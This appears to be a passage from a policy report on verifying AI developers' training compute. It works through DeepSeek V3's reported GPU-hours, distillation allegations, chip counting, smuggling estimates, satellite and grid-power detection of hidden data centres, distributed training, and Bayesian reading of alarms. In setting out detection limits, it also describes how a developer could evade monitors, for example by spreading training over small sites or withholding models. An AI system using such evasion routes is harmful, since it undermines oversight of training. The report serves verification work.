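V3 looked like a strong model with little reported training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. The two chips have the same peak speed, so their hours are comparable, and DeepSeek reported 9% as many. A monitor that used Llama to estimate what V3 needed, and believed the estimate was accurate to within a factor of 3, would have raised an alarm.

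Counting operations gives a different result. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for this stage. To finish in that time, each chip had to perform about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 35% of its peak in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and within the usual 30–50% range. The same speed is only about 17% of the chip's peak in FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. The reported run was therefore plausible and did not require extraordinary efficiency.

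Most of the difference from Llama comes from the models' designs. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. A monitor could have seen this in the published files and avoided the false alarm.

The report's other figures are also consistent. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On the company's 2,048-chip cluster, that would take about 54 days, consistent with its statement that pretraining took less than two months.

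This check has an important gap because the token count comes from DeepSeek itself. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens at the same speed, it would have needed 5.4 million hours. It could then have reported about half the tokens and half the hours, and the implied utilization would still have been 35%. The calculation shows that the reported hours were enough for the reported run, but not that DeepSeek reported all of the training.

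DeepSeek also never claimed that these hours covered all of V3's development, and its report excludes earlier research and experiments from the total. The report lists only 5,000 hours for post-training, but V3 learned from one of DeepSeek's R1-series models in that stage, and the figure presumably doesn't include that model's training. Similarly, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that R1's $294,000 training cost came on top of about $6 million for its base model.

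### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

People argued publicly about how many chips DeepSeek owned and whether it had obtained them legally, but those are separate questions. A company with 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in 54 days, and one with 50,000 could have done it in a little over two days. Both would have reported the same GPU-hours, so the calculation can't show how many chips the company had.

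DeepSeek's publications show that it had more chips than the V3 cluster. At its peak in early 2025, it was using 2,224 H800s to serve its models. *DeepSeek-R1* also mentions using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to prepare for training R1. Neither fact conflicts with the V3 report, which described only the chips used for one run.

The more serious allegations concern later models and newer chips. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), unnamed sources said that companies had installed the chips in countries where their sale was legal, then dismantled them after an inspection and shipped them to China.

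Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a similar allegation from an unnamed senior US official, who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. An official statement carries more weight than an anonymous tip to a newspaper, but without the underlying evidence it is still an allegation. It also does not directly concern the V3 run, which DeepSeek had completed more than a year earlier.

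Other evidence supports the view that DeepSeek used its H800s well. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia's technical support had helped the company. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that his letter quoted Nvidia crediting R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". Moolenaar was criticizing Nvidia, but the help he described also makes the low reported hours easier to believe.

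*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. A chip shortage would give DeepSeek a reason to train efficiently, but also a reason to seek banned chips, so the remark doesn't settle the dispute.

### The distillation allegations against DeepSeek

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own accounts and traffic, so it is well placed to detect unusual use. But it competes with the companies it accused, and its traffic records can't directly show what those companies did with the text.

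Training on that much text would take little compute. If each exchange were as long as the average fine-tuning example for R1, about 5,400 tokens, the total would be 86 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on them once would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of V3's pretraining compute. The benefit to the student could be much larger than this figure, because the teacher's developer has already done the training that made the answers good.

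The US government has since made the same accusation. In April 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3 and R1. It calls V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data.

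DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At least eight of the twelve teacher models on the advisory's list came out too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. They could have contributed to later versions under the same names. However, one of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the "late 2024 and mid-2025" period in which the agencies say the distillation took place. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been teachers for the originals.

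In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly, but says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. It says R1's later training used reasoning examples that its own models generated and human annotators helped edit. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

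DeepSeek has admitted indirect exposure to OpenAI's outputs, but deliberate distillation remains an allegation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers later reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on the outputs of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

The alleged distillation wouldn't change V3's operation count, because processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes the same arithmetic whoever wrote them. It would help explain why the model performed so well for that amount of training, so a monitor relying on benchmark scores would need to know about it.

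Because DeepSeek released the weights of both V3-Base and R1, outsiders could test its account. If OpenAI's influence came only from web pages, V3-Base should already resemble OpenAI's models, and R1 should resemble them only slightly more. Jang and colleagues found that a model picks up its teacher's sentence patterns during distillation and keeps them through later training. If R1 strongly resembled GPT-4o and V3-Base did not, that would therefore suggest that the fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's outputs, contrary to DeepSeek's description.

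## Bounding the compute outside monitored facilities

A shortfall sets a lower bound on the training a developer left out of its reports. To find out how much more it could have done, a monitor can count chips. The goal is an upper limit on unmonitored compute, the chips a developer can use and the monitor cannot see:

unmonitored chips ≤ chips acquired − chips retired − chips in monitored facilities

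"Acquired" has to include rented chips as well as purchased ones. To apply the formula to a whole country, the monitor would start with domestic production plus imports, minus exports.

In an illustrative case, a developer has acquired 1 million H100-equivalents, retired 60,000 and placed 840,000 in monitored facilities. That leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they could do:

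100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This would be enough to train three models at 10^26 FLOP each. The estimate is an upper bound, because some of the chips may be broken, in transit or without a building to house them.

A monitor with both bounds can narrow the range. In the earlier worked example, the developer's reports fell 40 million GPU-hours short of what its model needed, equivalent to 18,500 H100s running for 90 days. If that estimate is right and none of the missing hours were mislabelled work at known sites, the developer had between 18,500 and 100,000 chips elsewhere.

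The two bounds can also contradict each other. If the count left 5,000 chips outside monitored facilities, they could supply only 11 million chip-hours in 90 days. The monitor must then have overestimated the model's training compute, missed some chips or assumed too short a run. Over a year, the same chips could supply 44 million chip-hours, which would cover the shortfall.

### Why the count is hard to get right

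The formula subtracts one large number from another, so a small percentage error in either can be larger than the result. If the true number of acquired chips could be 5% above the monitor's figure, the ceiling in the example rises from 100,000 to 150,000. The monitor should subtract retired chips only when it has evidence of what happened to them, since a chip the developer says it scrapped or sold could still be running.

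Timing causes larger errors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, an average of about 113,000 a month. If a company growing that fast took a month to declare each delivery, its inventory would always be short by more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if it reported honestly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chips can take weeks or months to start operating after delivery, and that chipmakers sometimes record a sale when they ship chips to a server assembler, before the final customer receives them.

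The ceiling also depends on which chips are missing and the precision they train in. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, but the 3 × 10^26 figure assumes 16-bit training. If the missing chips were H100s training in 8-bit, the ceiling would be about twice as high. A fleet of Nvidia's Rubin chips with the same 8-bit rating would match only about 45,000 H100s in 16-bit training.

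### How much the public figures can account for

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were operating, according to Epoch AI. Those totals are already out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the 20 million would grow to around 50 million by the end of 2026. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is also growing, by about 2.5 times a year.

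Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share of this compute in its database of data centers at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. If the total stock is 50 million H100-equivalents, the other 54% would be about 27 million, or 270 times the number of missing chips in the example. Few of these are likely to be hidden on purpose. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, covers the United States best, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

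Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A monitor with full access to those five companies' inventories could trace most of the stock without using aerial imagery to find data centers. Geographic concentration also helps, since 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

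For a single developer, the public estimates are much too rough to find 100,000 missing chips. These are Epoch AI's figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 934,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1,541,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 875,000 |
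| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1,032,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 149,000 |

Even the narrowest interval is wider than 100,000 chips. Sales data have similar errors. Most intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. That database also omits smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips, although retirements probably make little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

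A useful upper bound therefore requires private records. Chipmakers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and a monitor could match their serial numbers against the chips in monitored facilities. The errors would then come mostly from resale, rental and smuggling.

### Rented chips and chips held by partners

Counting chips by ownership alone would badly understate the compute available to a developer that rents its chips. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was their only or main user. An inventory by owner would assign all of them to Amazon.

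The rental market has several layers. Meta owns a huge fleet of chips but rents additional chips from Google and CoreWeave, while Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. SpaceX has begun renting out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A monitor has to follow each chip to its final user, or it may count the chip twice or not at all.

A developer could honestly omit chips that a partner uses to serve its models. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips changes its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI models may have been up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, which would be more than 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI couldn't switch those chips to research, they wouldn't belong in its unmonitored compute, but the monitor would need to see the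 contract to know whether it could.

Cloud spending and power capacity give two estimates of how much compute a developer rents, and they sometimes disagree. For the end of 2024, OpenAI's cloud bills imply about 506,000 H100-equivalents, while its disclosed power capacity implies 384,000. The gap of 122,000 is larger than the number of missing chips in the example, and it can arise without anyone hiding anything. A year later, the two estimates agreed to within 6%.

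Financial records are also a poor way to spot one extra rental. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, the 40 million missing hours would cost about $78 million, or 1.1% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. An auditor who looked only at the yearly total would have no reason to notice the extra spending.

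The cloud provider's records are much better evidence. To bill a customer, the provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. It also runs the building, so it can measure power and network traffic with equipment the developer doesn't control. It may not be able to see the customer's code or data, and if the customer is a reseller, the provider may not know who is using the chips. A monitor could still add up the chip-hours that every provider sold to a developer and compare the total with the developer's report.

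### Smuggled chips

Counting only legal imports and domestic production underestimates China's compute because it misses smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first collected indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, which gave 530,000. It then estimated the number of sellers on the Chinese black market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses about undetected smuggling. Two cases account for nearly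 90% of the H100-equivalents in the first method's list of allegations, so that estimate would change a lot if either were wrong.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.8 million for China's whole stock and notes that a separate estimate was nearly the same. But it describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders know little about smuggling and about the chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remote use, which is generally legal.

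Shipping records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, compared with the $2.5 billion of hardware in the largest indictment. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

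These are national totals, and no one knows how the chips are divided among Chinese companies. A developer with 15% of the total in Epoch AI's central estimate would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as in the example.

### Checking where chips are

One of the two large smuggling allegations began with a count of chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equipment across Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were newer and faster models. The count did not show where the chips had gone, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

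A monitor could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message left, the chip is at most 200 km away. Each extra millisecond of network delay in the round trip adds 100 km to that limit. This check can often confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not in the right building. It also depends on a secret key that nobody can copy from the chip, since another device could otherwise answer in its place.

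Neither method finds a chip that was never on the monitor's list. If a listed chip fails a check, the monitor learns only that the chip isn't where it should be or isn't responding.

### Finding buildings from the air

Satellite images can reveal facilities that are missing from every list. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling fans, and estimates the number of chips from that capacity.

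Estimates based on cooling equipment can be accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch AI believes that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment, as when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building.

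Size is the main limit on which data centers can be found. Epoch AI warns that it misses many below 100 MW, though an analyst who knew where to look could recognize much smaller ones. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites 10 MW as the size above which satellites can readily detect a facility. At Parshall's figure of about 1.6 kW per H100, including cooling, a 100 MW site holds about 62,000 H100s. These could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 47 days at 40% utilization, so a site that current searches might overlook could train a leading model. A 10 MW site would need about 15 months for the same run.

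Images also don't show who is using a building. Epoch AI writes that the arrangement between a cloud company and an AI developer for a given site is often secret. Finding an undeclared data center would raise the upper bound for every developer that could have rented it.

### Finding chips by their electricity use

Smaller sites still need power, and utilities already measure it. Parshall studied whether the US grid could reveal a site with as few as 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that could go unregistered under the international agreement described earlier. Each chip, including its share of the server, draws about 1 kW, and cooling adds about 60%, so the site would use around 26 kW. That is about 20 times the average American household's use, so Parshall rules out ordinary homes as locations.

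#### Sites with their own meter

A standalone site in a commercial building would stand out because AI chips in continuous use stay close to their peak power day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed, so their average load is typically about half of their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. In a nationally representative model, almost no buildings did.

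About 943,000 US commercial buildings each draw more than 25 kW on average. If the same shares held for all of them, inspectors would have roughly a dozen to 7,000 false positives to rule out. The range is wide because the measured sample isn't representative and the representative data are simulated, but even 7,000 visits would be manageable for a national agency.

Utilities have caught smaller users this way. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kW, a seventh of the load of a 16-chip site. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to look for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that those sites used 20–40 kW each. BC Hydro eventually reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

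Parshall thinks similar comparisons could detect a 16-chip site from measurements on the lines leaving a local substation, especially at night, when other loads are steadier. This is less certain because the supporting measurements come from the Caltech campus, and Parshall found no public data from the type of meter that utilities use at that point in the grid.

#### Sites behind a larger user's meter

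Chips inside a factory or office block are harder to find because the building's own power use can mask theirs. Parshall assumes that a building would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites could conceal a group of 16 chips. The monitor couldn't tell from grid data alone which of these sites hold chips, so it would have to inspect some of them.

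Random inspections work better than one might expect, because the monitor only has to find one of the sites. If K of N possible hosts contain hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − n / N)^K

A 10^26 FLOP run on groups of 16 chips would need about 131 sites if it had to finish within two years. Visiting 5,300 of the 235,000 hosts, or 2.3%, would give a 95% chance of finding one. The required number of inspections falls as the run gets larger:

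| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | Inspections a year in Parshall's hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety regulator conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. The table assumes that inspectors recognize hidden chips whenever they visit the right site. If they recognized the chips only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

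Smaller runs are the weak point, and better algorithms would make them more valuable. If training efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today with about 22 sites, and the number of inspections in the third column would rise from 2,600 to about 15,000. A treaty that slowed research on algorithms would also slow this change.

#### One large site

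A single site would need roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 MW to complete a 10^27 FLOP run within two years. Parshall expects satellites to find a standalone facility of that size. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to mask a 32 MW load.

This estimate assumes 8-bit training at 40% utilization with no downtime. In a 16-bit format, the same run would take about 40,000 chips and 64 MW. The two-year limit also assumes that a treaty has slowed progress. Otherwise, a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to start such a long run. Parshall estimates that, at the present rate of progress, the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months. Finishing in that time would require about 107,000 H100s and 170 MW, which would be much easier to find.

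#### When the grid data are not enough

All of Parshall's results concern the United States and depend on trustworthy meters. They would not apply in a country whose government was helping the developer and controlled the grid data. Parshall also leaves out sites that have their own generators and no grid connection, although satellites might still find a large one.

The 26 kW figure will fall as chips improve. A group of newer Nvidia chips with the same computing power would use about 15–18 kW. That is still far more than a household uses, but more buildings could conceal it.

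### Training spread across many small sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes. This requires much less communication, so the sites can be far apart. Distributed training could undermine any rule that applies only to large clusters.

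The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the international agreement, has acknowledged this problem in the first draft. The draft required registration for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and prohibited linking smaller groups of chips to train together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this prohibition would have been hard to enforce, because the owner of one small group could deny being part of a network.

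MIRI's main remedy is to limit the memory of unregistered clusters to 1,280 GB. Each site needs to hold a full copy of the model, so this caps the size of the model that the sites can train together. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same performance. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites.

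Parshall's figures suggest that the memory limit is a strong barrier to the largest training runs but a weak one to runs the size of many current models. It raises the number of 16-chip sites needed from 1,313 to 33,838 for a 10^27 FLOP run, but only from 131 to 298 for a 10^26 FLOP run and from 13 to 15 for a 10^25 FLOP run.

The strength of MIRI's argument about secrecy also depends on the amount of compute. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a distributed network could stay hidden, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any of them might talk. This is persuasive for 10^27 FLOP, but for 10^26 FLOP, Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain the roughly 130 sites needed. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as one of the few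 methods ready for use now, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

Much of the disagreement is about how efficient distributed training would be at a large scale. MIRI's estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Parshall uses a modified version of the simulator and finds that splitting a run adds little computation unless there are very many sites with little memory and bandwidth. The two analyses therefore share a source of error. If real networks are less efficient than the simulator predicts, a developer would need more sites, and inspectors would have an easier job.

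MIRI also proposes tracking nearly all existing chips from the start of an agreement and allowing countries to demand inspections of suspicious sites. Tracking addresses the problem most directly, because a developer needs the same chips whether it keeps them in one building or spreads them across many.

### What a shortfall leaves unknown

Even a well-supported shortfall is only a total of missing chip-hours. The 40 million hours in the example could be 18,500 H100s running for 90 days, 4,600 for a year or 100,000 for 17 days. These clusters would draw roughly 30 MW, 7 MW and 160 MW, so the monitor can't tell how large a facility to look for.

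The shortfall doesn't show who owns the chips either. The developer may have bought them, rented them under its own name or relied on a partner. If the monitor has records from every major cloud company and none of those companies sold the missing hours, a privately owned site or a provider outside the system becomes more likely. This inference is less reliable if the list of providers is incomplete.

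The training date is also uncertain, and the monitor needs it to compare the shortfall with the number of chips that were unaccounted for at the time. A developer with 100,000 chips unaccounted for today may have had only 10,000 unaccounted for when it trained the model.

An unmonitored site may have served customers or done other work besides training the model that exposed it, so the shortfall also does not show the site's full purpose.

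Finally, the developer may no longer be using the chips. If it rented them, it could have returned them the day the run ended, leaving no unmonitored compute to find. If it kept all 18,500 running at 40% utilization, they could do another 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the next six months, enough to train a second model of the same size.

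## How far an alarm, or its absence, should change the estimate

After an alarm, the probability that the developer hid some training depends on how likely hidden training was before the test and how good the test is. In a hypothetical example, the monitor starts with a 5% chance that a developer carried out a hidden training run this year. If the developer did, there is a 30% chance that one of its releases will show a shortfall large enough to trigger an alarm. If it did not, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm.

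Among 2,000 developers in this position, about 100 would have hidden runs, and 30 of those would trigger an alarm. Of the other 1,900, 95 would trigger one too. Only 30 of the 125 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a hidden run from 5% to 24%. Of the 1,875 developers that trigger no alarm, 70 would have hidden runs, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability only to 3.7%.

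Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

probability after an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

probability after silence = (p × (1 − d)) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

where p is the prior probability (the one the monitor starts with), d is the chance that a hidden run triggers an alarm, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
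|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3.7% |
| Prior probability of 1% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Prior probability of 20% | 60% | 16% |
| 10% of hidden runs trigger an alarm | 10% | 4.7% |
| 90% of hidden runs trigger an alarm | 49% | 0.6% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| False-alarm rate of 10% | 14% | 3.9% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much stronger evidence of a hidden run, but it hardly changes how much the absence of an alarm should lower the estimate. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the test catches most hidden runs.

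### Choosing the inputs

The prior is the hardest input to defend, because nobody has a record of how often AI developers hide training. A chip count can help set it. If the monitor is confident that a developer has no more than 5,000 H100s outside its monitored facilities, a hidden 10^26 FLOP run would take about 19 months, so the chance that the developer completed one there this year should be close to zero. A credible tip from an employee would raise the prior. With these detection and false-alarm rates, a single alarm makes hidden training more likely than not only if the prior is above about 14%.

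The monitor must also not count the same evidence twice. If it raised its prior because a new model seemed surprisingly strong, it can't treat the shortfall it calculated from that model's strength as new evidence.

The 30% detection rate is the chance that the developer releases the hidden model multiplied by the chance that the release triggers an alarm. For example, the developer might release half of its hidden models, and 60% of those releases might trigger an alarm. With a compute estimate accurate to within a factor of 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate, a release has a 60% chance of triggering an alarm if the developer hid about 72% of the model's training, and about a 27% chance if it hid half.

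Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the detection rate, which the table holds fixed. A test strict enough for a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 17% of hidden runs, down from 30%. An alarm would then mean a 47% chance of hidden training, not 61%.

A yes-or-no alarm also discards information, because a large shortfall is stronger evidence than one that barely crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer either reported all the compute used to train a released model or hid 72% of it. An estimate of three times the reported compute is about 3.7 times as likely if the developer hid training as if it reported everything. An estimate of six times the reported compute is 27 times as likely. If a monitor initially put the probability of hidden training at 5%, the lower estimate would raise it to 16% and the higher one to 59%.

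These figures assume that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In practice, the monitor may occasionally make a huge mistake, such as counting a model's inactive parameters. A very large shortfall should therefore also prompt the monitor to check its own work.

### Testing many releases

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a monitor runs 20 independent tests on honest developers, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

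1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A monitor that tests every major release could easily run 20 tests in a year. If it announced one alarm without mentioning the 19 tests that found nothing, the public would take the alarm too seriously.

The monitor could make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 tests at 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per test. But this would lower the chance of an alarm from 60% to about 19% when a developer releases a model after hiding 72% of its training. It may be better to accept some false alarms and treat each alarm as a reason for a second check that takes little effort.

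A second alarm is valuable if it comes from independent evidence. In the example, an alarm is six times as likely with a hidden run as without one, so the first alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden run by six, from 1:19 to 6:19. A second independent alarm of the same quality would raise them to 36:19, a probability of 65%.

If the two tests share a wrong assumption, the second alarm adds little evidence and the probability stays close to 24%. The same assumption could also cause false alarms for half the industry at once, so a sudden cluster of alarms may mean the monitor's method is out of date.

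### Why silence is weak evidence

Many hidden runs would never produce a release the monitor could test. The developer might keep the model for its own staff, who could use it to write code and run experiments.

The developer might also release the model late. If the monitor reviews each year's releases in December and a hidden model comes out the following March, the monitor will miss it in that year's review. Rules on AI development could lengthen the wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses rules that would make companies wait a set number of months before using a new model for AI research. Some versions would delay only this internal use, while others would also delay release to customers. If release were delayed by six months, the monitor could learn nothing about the latest six months of training from even an honest developer's releases.

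The developer might also use the hidden model only to improve a different one. It could train a large model in secret, have that model write solutions to difficult problems, and train a smaller model on the solutions at a monitored facility. If the monitor counted the operations used to train the smaller model, the report would account for all of them. A benchmark-based estimate might still show a shortfall in reported compute, but distillation from another company's model would explain it equally well.

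The developer may never finish the model. A run that fails after two months leaves nothing to release, but it may still have broken a limit on training.

Years without an alarm can lower the estimate only so far if some developers never release the models they train in hidden runs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer is the kind that hides a run every year. If each hidden run had an independent 30% chance of triggering an alarm, five years without one would lower that probability to about 1.1%. But if half of the developers that hide runs always withheld the resulting models, the absence of alarms could never rule them out, and the probability would not fall below about 2.6% however many years passed.

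### Models that developers have not released

The gap between what developers have trained and what they have released is already large. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

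None of this suggests that either company hid training, and a monitor with access to the job logs might find every one of these models in them. But an honest developer may hold back its best model for reasons unrelated to monitoring, so a monitor can't treat a missing release as suspicious. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

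The delay also weakens the release test. If half of the hidden models that would have triggered an alarm were released after the monitor finished its review, the detection rate in the example would fall from 30% to 15%. The chance of hidden training would then be 14% after an alarm and 4.5% without one.

Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model before it becomes a product. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Accidents can also reveal models. Mills says unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

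A proof gives the monitor a date by which the model existed and some idea of its ability. It is a poor basis for estimating training compute, though, because the developer chose which result to publish and may have used an enormous amount of compute to find the proof. Outsiders also can't benchmark the model or measure its speed. Still, the monitor now knows to ask the developer which of the reported jobs produced the model.

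Developers can usually also choose whether to publish a result, so one that wanted to conceal a model could withhold its proofs. This evidence is therefore most likely to reveal models whose developers have the least reason to hide them.

### Withholding models to avoid the test

Once developers know that a monitor examines releases, those hiding a training run have a reason not to release the resulting model. Suppose this cuts the share of hidden models that reach the public from a half to a tenth. The detection rate in the example would drop from 30% to 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. An alarm would then raise the probability of a hidden run only from 5% to 5.9%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 4.95%. A monitor that kept using the old detection rate would put the probability after an alarm at 24%.

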